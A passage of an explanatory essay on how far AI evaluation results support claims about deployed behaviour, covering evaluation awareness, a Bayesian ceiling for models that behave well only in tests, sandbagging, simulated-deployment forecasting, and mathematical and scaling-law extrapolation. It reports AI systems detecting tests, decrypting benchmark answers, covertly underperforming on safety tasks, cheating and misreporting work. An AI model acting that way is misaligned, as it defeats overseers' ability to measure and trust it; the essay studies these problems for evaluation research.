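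These results are encouraging, but the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations, and both drew their prompts from the same source. Real use may involve billions of prompts, and they may differ from those tested. Ten scores is also a small number for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts vary with the sample and that a small evaluation may not reach the extreme tail.

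The assumption about the tail matters most when failures have a different cause from the high scores seen in testing. Suppose that 1 prompt in 50,000 contains a coincidence that nearly always makes the model fail, as the redirected home folder might, and that no other prompt comes close to causing a failure. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing every such prompt. Its ten highest scores then come entirely from ordinary prompts, and the line through them may fit well but forecast almost no risk. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about two of the prompts that cause failures. The forecast is more trustworthy when the chance of failure rises gradually across prompts, so that the near misses in testing have the same cause as the failures in use. To find out whether the causes match, a tester needs evidence other than the scores, such as an estimate made from the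 model's internals.

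## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

The rule of three and similar methods describe how a model would perform in more sessions like those already tested. People who rely on the model want to know how it will behave in deployment, where users have real files and nobody is scoring it. Transfer is the inference from test results to behaviour in deployment, and a larger sample does not make that inference more reliable.

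### What transfer requires

Test results can fail to predict a model's behaviour in use because the test measures the wrong property, its inputs differ from those in deployment, or the model behaves differently when tested.

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the property it is named for. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer in those cases did not show that the model could find the information by searching. Answers to such benchmarks also leak onto the web through papers and blog posts, where a model can come across them by accident. A test of the file-deletion claim would have a similar fault if it gave full marks to a model that crashed before it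 reached the files.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in testing and those it receives in use. OpenAI encountered this with a model built to work for long stretches. Its evaluations missed failures that appeared when its own staff used the model, and it paused internal deployment. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, and reports that models that did better on them were safer in use. The company concluded that test sessions should be as long as real ones.

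Even if a test measures the right thing on realistic inputs, the model may detect the test and behave differently than it would in use. In an online post, Ivanov quotes a system card reporting that Anthropic's researchers suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals representing that it is being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Some of its good behaviour in the audit had therefore depended on detecting the audit.

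Reading the transcripts would reveal the BrowseComp problem, and drawing tasks from real use would reduce distribution shift. Neither method is sure to help if a model behaves well only when it recognises the test, because its transcripts may look exactly like those of a model that also behaves well in use.

### The ceiling set by test-only good behaviour

Suppose an assessor gives a new model a 60% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of being openly faulty, and a 10% chance of being sound only in tests. An openly faulty model misbehaves in tests as it does in use, and we can say that it passes any one test half the time. Sound models always pass, and so do test-only models. After n independent passes, Bayes's theorem gives

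P(sound | n passes) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30 × 0.5^n + 0.10)

One pass raises the probability of soundness to 0.71, three raise it to 0.81, and ten raise it to 0.86. After ten passes, the openly faulty models contribute almost nothing to the calculation, which leaves 0.60/0.70, or 0.857. As with the skilled concealer in the earlier example, no number of passes can change the odds between a sound model and a test-only one, which stay at 6 to 1. The passes do raise the probability of test-only good behaviour from 10% to 14%, because they nearly rule out the openly faulty models.

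To get above this ceiling, the tester needs a test that sound models pass more often than test-only models do. If test-only models pass it a tenth as often, the likelihood ratio is 10. One pass then raises the odds of soundness from 6:1 to 60:1, and the probability from 0.86 to 0.98. The table shows how both figures depend on the prior for test-only good behaviour, with the prior for open faults kept at 0.30.

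| Prior for "sound only in tests" | Prior for "sound" | Ceiling from ordinary passes | After also passing a test with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The ceiling holds strictly only if the test-only model recognises every test. Suppose it doesn't recognise 1 test in 100, and fails half of those. It then passes any one test with probability 0.995, and about 460 independent passes would give a ratio of 10. But tests from one suite tend to share a format, and if the model recognises that format, the 460 passes provide little more evidence than one.

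### Whether a high prior for test-only behaviour is justified

The 10% in this example is invented, and the ceiling depends on it. Nobody can estimate the true figure from ordinary test results, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same results as one that also behaves well in use.

There is good evidence that recent models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) and a second paper both report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment. According to the first paper, the evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

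Recognising a test matters only if the model acts on it, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore shows that the tests affected the model's behaviour, but not whether the model behaved better in them than it would in use.

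A model can also behave better in a test without having a hidden plan. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models' judgements about war changed when researchers told them explicitly that they were testing alignment. For nine of the models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The researchers note that this does not establish deception. The models may have responded to a cue about what mattered. An evaluator who saw only the judgements made under that cue would still misjudge how the models decide without it.

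Other findings support a lower prior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem artificially strengthened or weakened models' awareness of tests, the effects varied in both direction and size. The same paper notes that models which mention a test often behave more safely, so the effects are not evenly balanced.

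Some models also suspect a test when there are few signs of one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore also behave well in a substantial part of its real work. The paper's title suggests that models may also sometimes misbehave because they think this is what researchers want to see.

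Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a weak version of the hypothesis with a strong one. The weak version is that a model behaves somewhat better in tests than in use. Anthropic's suppression experiment supports this, and a prior well above 10% seems reasonable for many recent models. The strong version, which the calculation uses, is that the model passes every ordinary test but has a serious fault in use. The same experiment gives this much less support. With the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than two other Claude models did without suppression, but less often than a third, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 10% prior for the strong version looks fairly high for an ordinary chat model, though not absurd for one whose developer kept retraining it until it passed.

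### Deliberate underperformance

Tests also give only limited support to claims that a model cannot do something. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers both sandbagging that people instruct a model to do and sandbagging that the model chooses itself.

In the earlier example, evaluators had a 95% chance of bringing out an ability if the model had it, so failing to find it gave a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of its absence. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hold back throughout the tests. The chance of missing an existing ability then rises from 5% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and the ratio falls to 6.9. Even if the evaluators always found the ability when the model did not hold back, the ratio would be only 10.

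An unexpectedly low score does not show why a model underperformed. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that the company had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and did not want to refuse openly. The explanation matters little for estimating the model's ability, because the lower score understates it either way.

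### Replaying real conversations before release

Building a test from real conversations can reduce both distribution shift and evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated grader flags misbehaviour in these replies, and the rate of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model in use. After release, the team checks the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

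The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which the outcomes could not have influenced. For the earlier models, the team compared the simulation with the outcomes in retrospect.

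According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The company adds that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

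To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. This removed any difference in what users were asking, so the remaining error had to come from the simulation, which accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had perfectly imitated the software around the model, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. At least in these releases, changes in users' requests from one model to the next caused less error than differences between the simulated browser and other tools and those in the real product.

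A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than one that takes less work. When a rate of prohibited content changed by at least half between successive models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual evaluation, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13. But overall, the simulation was only about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Where the rate changed by at least half, it came closer in 8 of 11, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

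The team also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections weakened the case for its method. The same grader scored both the simulated and the real replies, so the forecast could look accurate even if the grader missed a kind of misbehaviour in both.

The most important result for the ceiling concerns whether GPT-5.2 can tell evaluations from real use. The team had it read complete records of its own work and classify each as one or the other. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as evaluations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The team also measured how often the model reasoned about oversight while working, which researchers call metagaming. This happened in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment evaluations and in 0.12% of real conversations.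 On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

If a model that behaves well only in tests cannot tell the simulation from real use, it should misbehave at the same rate in both. A clean result then counts against test-only good behaviour as well as against open faults, but it counts for less the rarer the fault is. Against a model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 replies, about 230,000 clean simulated replies give the ratio of 10 that raised the probability of soundness to 0.98. Against a model that misbehaves in 1 of every 10 million, the same number of clean replies gives a ratio of only about 1.02. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

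Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. The ChatGPT study excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides no direct evidence about deleted files. A separate experiment used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. A second model compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network services.

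That judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may detect what the judge missed. In a later post, OpenAI accepts that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal the simulation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to measure again, for each new model, how well it recognises simulations.

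### Checking the method with public conversations

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's conversations, so the company tried the method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used the public data to compare two models on a given kind of misbehaviour, they identified the better one 63.9% of the time.

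Predictions from public chat data were much less accurate for agentic work than for chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two further models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But in six categories connected with agentic work, such as misreporting which tasks the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles a long coding session. An auditor could reasonably use WildChat to check how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but would learn little from it about an agent with access to a user's files.

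Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge model objected to their replies to WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with scores from Petri, a tool that stages invented scenarios to elicit serious misbehaviour such as deception. For the 11 models that had both scores, the rank correlation was 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know why the two agree so closely. Everyday conversations may reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failings, such as complying too readily or making up facts. The second explanation would mean that Petri has a problem with construct validity.

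### Models that do worse in tests than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in a safety evaluation than in comparable moments in real use. The evaluation tested whether an agent would respect a warning it came across. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually assume the reverse, that models behave better when they recognise a test. The news site Infobae gives the differences as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and says that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records.

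Statements that the model was in a test appeared in its reasoning in 57% to 84% of the evaluation runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases. But what the model thought the test was measuring seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads. This may be because a model on guard against planted instructions can mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

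The runs in which the model guessed correctly may also have been the easier ones, which could explain these figures. To test this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. The experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change the score, but doesn't prove that they account for the whole gap. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that the test cases only approximately match the real ones, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks in the evaluation.

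If sound models often misread a test, failing it is weaker evidence of a fault. In the earlier counting example, 90% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones passed, so a failure was 2.8 bits of evidence against soundness. If misreadings lower the pass rate of sound models to 60% and leave that of faulty ones unchanged, a failure provides only 0.8 bits. A pass is also weaker evidence of soundness, since its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.

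### Claude Fable 5.2 and the direction of the bias

A small experiment from the same month points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

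In the post, peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. Both versions of the prompt were also tests, so the 34% figure doesn't estimate how often the model cheats in real work. Still, a fall of that size is hard to put down to chance, and other results in the post suggest that tests may have made the model look better than it is. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's own benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But it also cheated on a coding task from another benchmark, which had known loopholes and no deliberate trap, and peralice came to think that Fable 5.2 misreports its work and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

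This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation makes no significant difference. The models and tasks were different, which may fully explain the conflict. But peralice also told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. Hsu and Arnesen found that stating the objective does matter.

Tests can therefore overstate or understate a model's good behaviour, so an assessor cannot correct for the bias by taking a fixed amount off every score. A developer who assumes that tests always overstate good behaviour would have misjudged all six OpenAI models, and one who assumes that they always understate it might be badly wrong about Fable 5.2. Without a comparison against real use, an assessor should widen the range of plausible rates in both directions.

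Comparisons between models are safer to rely on than absolute rates, but they can still be wrong. OpenAI reports that models which did better on the warnings evaluation also tended to do better in use. However, the gap between test and use varied by 27 points across the six models, so a model could score 20 points below another in the evaluation and still do better in use.

Evaluators can test how much a score depends on what they tell the model about the test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* recommends treating disclosure of a test's purpose as an experimental variable. An evaluator could run the same tasks with no stated purpose, with the true one and with a false one. If the score changes as much as Fable 5.2's did, none of the versions can be assumed to represent real use without further evidence. A steady score is more reassuring, but a model that recognises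 the test in every version and has already worked out what it measures would also produce one.

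## Extending a numerical pattern beyond the range tested

Even if a test measures the right thing and the model behaves as it would in use, the claim often covers cases outside the range tested. Developers may test hour-long sessions but rely on the model in day-long ones, or measure this year's models to plan for next year's. Mathematicians make a similar inference when they check a pattern for small numbers and expect it to hold for all numbers. Sometimes a later proof shows whether the pattern holds, and we can then judge how good the numerical evidence was.

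### Three patterns that fail

In 1919, George Pólya sorted the whole numbers by whether they have an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. From 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to any point seemed to belong to the odd group. The philosopher Alan Baker writes in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* that Pólya checked this up to 1,500 and then conjectured that it always holds, though others say he only posed the question. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the pattern fails somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that it first fails at 906,150,257, about 600,000 times as far as Pólya had checked. In the stretch of about 338,000 numbers that begins there, the even group leads by only 829 at most, out of more than 906 million numbers counted.

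The Mertens conjecture is about a function M(x), which counts only numbers up to x that no prime divides twice. M(x) is how many of these have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. The conjecture is that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x when x is greater than 1. Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 in 1897 and called this very probable. R. D. von Sterneck extended the calculations, with a few values as high as 5 million, and proposed a limit half as large for x above 200. He called it extremely probable, but according to te Riele (2015), in *The Mertens conjecture*, a later check found errors in 9 of his 16 highest values. Von Sterneck's limit fails when x is about 7.7 billion.

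No direct calculation has found a violation of Mertens's own limit. Te Riele reports that M(x)/√x stays between −0.525 and 0.571 for all x from 200 to 10^14. Yet Odlyzko and te Riele's *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* proved in 1985 that this ratio rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. Their proof doesn't identify any x where the conjecture fails, and they suspected that there is none below 10^20, or perhaps even 10^30.

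The third pattern concerns an estimate of the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so the estimate adds up 1/ln t for values of t up to x. The continuous form of this sum is called the logarithmic integral. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. It is too high in every case that anyone has calculated, and Jan Büthe showed in 2015 that this continues up to 10^19. But J. E. Littlewood had already proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. His student Stanley Skewes calculated upper limits for the point of the first switch, now called Skewes's number. These limits were so large that they have to be written as towers of powers, but later work lowered the limit to a little over 10^316.

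### Why the failures lie so far out

The usual explanation is much the same for all three patterns. Each quantity, when divided by √x or something close to it, behaves like a steady value plus infinitely many waves. The frequencies of these waves come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes. This simple picture assumes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where those zeros lie, but the three disproofs do not depend on that hypothesis.

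The waves rise and fall with the logarithm of x. The slowest completes a cycle each time x grows by a factor of about 1.56, so checking every number up to 10^14 covers only about 72 of its cycles. Checking a hundred times as many numbers adds about ten more. Usually some waves are high while others are low, so they largely cancel, and the pattern fails only when enough of them peak together.

For the Mertens conjecture, that takes a rare coincidence. The tallest wave adds at most 0.18 to M(x)/√x, based on the heights that te Riele gives. If the 54 tallest of the first 400 waves all peaked at the same point, they would add only just over 1. For the estimate of the number of primes, several hundred waves have to line up. As with the near-identical prompts discussed earlier, the amount of independent evidence is much smaller than the number of cases checked.

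Theory provided better grounds for doubting the Mertens conjecture than the tables did. In 1942, A. E. Ingham showed that M(x)/√x must eventually exceed every limit unless the zeros satisfy certain exact arithmetic relations, and nobody could think of a reason why they should. Odlyzko and te Riele write that most experts therefore concluded that the conjecture was unlikely to be true, more than forty years before it was disproved. When Ingham published his result, no calculation had broken even von Sterneck's tighter limit.

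Other patterns of this kind fail much sooner. Counting upward, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are at least as numerous as those that leave remainder 1 until 26,861, where the second group first takes the lead. An estimate of the number of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, first falls below the true count at 1,369,391. Someone who checked only the first thousand cases could not tell which of these patterns would fail at a five-digit number and which might hold up to numbers with 316 digits.

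### Whether small cases can support a general claim

Richard Guy collected dozens of misleading patterns under what he jokingly called the strong law of small numbers. There are few small numbers and they appear in many patterns, so coincidences are common. For example, 2^p − 1 is prime when p is 2, 3, 5 or 7, but 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89. Suppose a mathematician looks through 1,000 possible patterns, each with a 1% chance of fitting the first few cases by accident. About ten will fit, and these are the ones the mathematician will remember and perhaps publish.

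Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that checking cases gives no support at all to a claim about all whole numbers. Every number that anyone can check is small compared with nearly all the others, and size affects the properties of numbers. Primes and squares, for example, become rarer as numbers get larger. Baker therefore considered the checked cases a biased sample as well as a vanishingly small one.

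Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman objected that scientists also have a restricted sample, because they observe only things near us in space and time. They asked why this should make induction worthless in mathematics if it does not in science. Baker replied that we know in advance that size matters to numbers, whereas we have no such reason to think that distance from us matters to physical objects. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the claim that the sample is biased, and a biased sample can still provide evidence.

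How much evidence the checked cases provide depends on where a failure would be expected. Suppose an assessor thinks that, if a pattern is false, its first failure is equally likely to come at any power of ten up to 10^400. Checking every number up to 10^16 rules out 16/400, or 4%, of the possible failures. The likelihood ratio in favour of the pattern is then 1/0.96, or 1.04, about 0.06 bits of evidence. If the assessor instead has reason to expect any failure below 10^20, the same check rules out 80% of the possibilities, and the ratio is 5, or 2.3 bits. So Baker's original conclusion was too strong, but someone who only counts the successful cases will not know which ratio applies.

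Baker still thinks that the sample is biased, but he now argues that the bias usually makes the evidence stronger. Suppose we want to test a claimed upper limit on human strength. A thousand professional athletes are not typical people, but if all of them fall within the limit, this supports the claim more than a thousand people chosen at random would. Baker argues that small numbers are a similarly demanding test, because they include the first examples of most important properties and many of the rare combinations. For example, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144. If a general claim is going to fail because of some unusual combination of properties, it will often fail for a small number.

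Baker claims only modest support from the first 1,000 numbers, and he allows for exceptions. Only three perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) lie below 1,000, so checking that far gives little evidence about whether all perfect numbers are even. The smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways is as large as 87,539,319 because larger numbers have more possible sums. Baker also says that Pólya had good evidence for his conjecture even though it turned out to be false. Evidence can favour a false claim, but this example does not suit Baker's argument very well. Pólya's pattern fails when slow waves in a running total line up, and nothing makes that especially likely among the first 1,000 numbers.

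Finding no failures on deliberately awkward file-handling tasks supports a claim about ordinary tasks more strongly than finding none on easy tasks. But small models may be a poor guide to large ones if the failure requires an ability that only the large ones have.

### When numerical support is stronger

Numerical evidence is more convincing when a theory predicts where failures should occur. For example, people have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, up to 4 × 10^18. Larger even numbers tend to have more such sums, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* notes that even numbers around 100,000 always have at least 500. If primes were scattered at random with the same average density, a number expected to have 500 sums would have none with probability about e^(−500), or less than 1 in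 10^200. Primes are not random, so this does not prove the conjecture, but it suggests that any counterexample would probably be small. The checks have therefore covered the range where a counterexample was most likely, whereas checks of the Mertens conjecture probably stopped far short of that range.

A successful prediction also provides stronger evidence when it specifies the size of an effect precisely. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and Littlewood published a formula for the number of twin primes. It predicts about 440,368 pairs below 100 million, and the true number is 440,312. A rival hypothesis might treat every number of pairs from 0 to 880,000 as equally likely. If the formula's errors are of the size expected from chance, typically about √440,000, or 660, a result this close to the prediction is about 530 times as probable under the formula as under the rival. That ratio amounts to about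 nine bits of evidence. A more sensible rival would reduce the ratio, but a vague prediction such as "there will be many pairs" would have provided almost no evidence.

The formula predicts 8,248 pairs below one million, which is more than the actual 8,169. It predicts 58,754 below ten million, which is fewer than the actual 58,980. The formula remains accurate throughout, but the pattern "the estimate is always too high" fails. A trend can therefore predict the approximate size of a quantity very well and still be a poor guide to a finer property, such as whether the quantity is above or below the estimate.

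### Scaling laws and training error

AI developers rely on numerical trends called scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its training error, or loss, is lower when it gives, on average, a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. If nothing else limits performance, loss is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) raised to the power −0.076, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower.

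A law that fits well can still lead to bad advice. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, adjusted the training schedule to suit each run and found that size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used the same computing power. Loss fell predictably in both studies, but the earlier advice was wrong because of how the experimenters had trained the models they used to fit the curve.

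A smooth fall in loss also may not predict a particular behaviour, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a million tests a certain skill, and that the model's probability of getting it right rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only about 4.6 millionths. That change is too small to notice against a typical loss of around 2.

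OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes some patterns that continued beyond the range tested and one that reversed. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems. But extrapolation would have failed on hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a decision by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 improved.

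### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many cases in which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until model size reached 13 billion parameters. The paper called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the smaller models' results.

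In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a scorer gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
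|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the left-hand column looks like a sudden one in the right-hand column. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers to give partial credit, the jump became a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the right option highest.

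This explains why some jumps appear, but the jumps can still be important. A command that is 90% correct may still delete the wrong folder, so for some claims the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. It therefore helps to forecast the smoother quantity first and then calculate what it implies for the outcome of interest. In the example, the small models' score of about 0.1% on whole answers would give an evaluator little basis for a forecast, but measuring their 50% rate per token would at least let the evaluator see progress towards success.

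Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models. By measuring how far this training shifted the jump, Snell and colleagues could in some cases predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That warning is useful, but it covers a much smaller range than the ten-thousandfold one over which OpenAI had forecast loss.

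### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

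These horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date, but the rate depends on which models the analyst includes. A fit over 2019–2025 gives a doubling time of 207 days. For models released since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days. At the slower rate, the horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year, and at the faster rate, 17-fold. After two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 25.

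The longer series has more data and the shorter one is more recent, but neither advantage is decisive. If developers changed their methods around 2024 in a way that will keep speeding up growth, the older models are of little use for estimating the current rate. If the change gave a one-off boost, the recent rate will not last. There is no equivalent of Hardy and Littlewood's formula here, because no accepted theory predicts what the doubling time should be, so the fit alone cannot show which explanation is right. Six years of growth at the slower rate is also only about 11 doublings, which is a short record for forecasting several more.

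The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of years. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The table shows how long it would take, starting from each estimate, to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work.

| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Wait if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Wait if it doubles every 207 days |
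|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 346 days | 804 days |
| 71 hours | 110 days | 255 days |
| More than 270 hours | Already reached | Already reached |

The forecast therefore ranges from "already" to more than two years, although every row describes the same model. Counting cheating attempts as successes rather than failures must raise the estimate. The choice between these rules should depend on the claim, and should preferably be made before anyone sees the scores. A customer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because the work was not done properly. But an evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do month-long tasks should not, because a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly.

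METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time lies beyond the range tested, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and any model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times longer. A model that solves 16 of the 20 would have an estimated horizon of 80 hours, and one that solves 12 would have a horizon of about 26 hours. The difference of four tasks changes the estimate by a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast by roughly five or eleven months at the two rates above.

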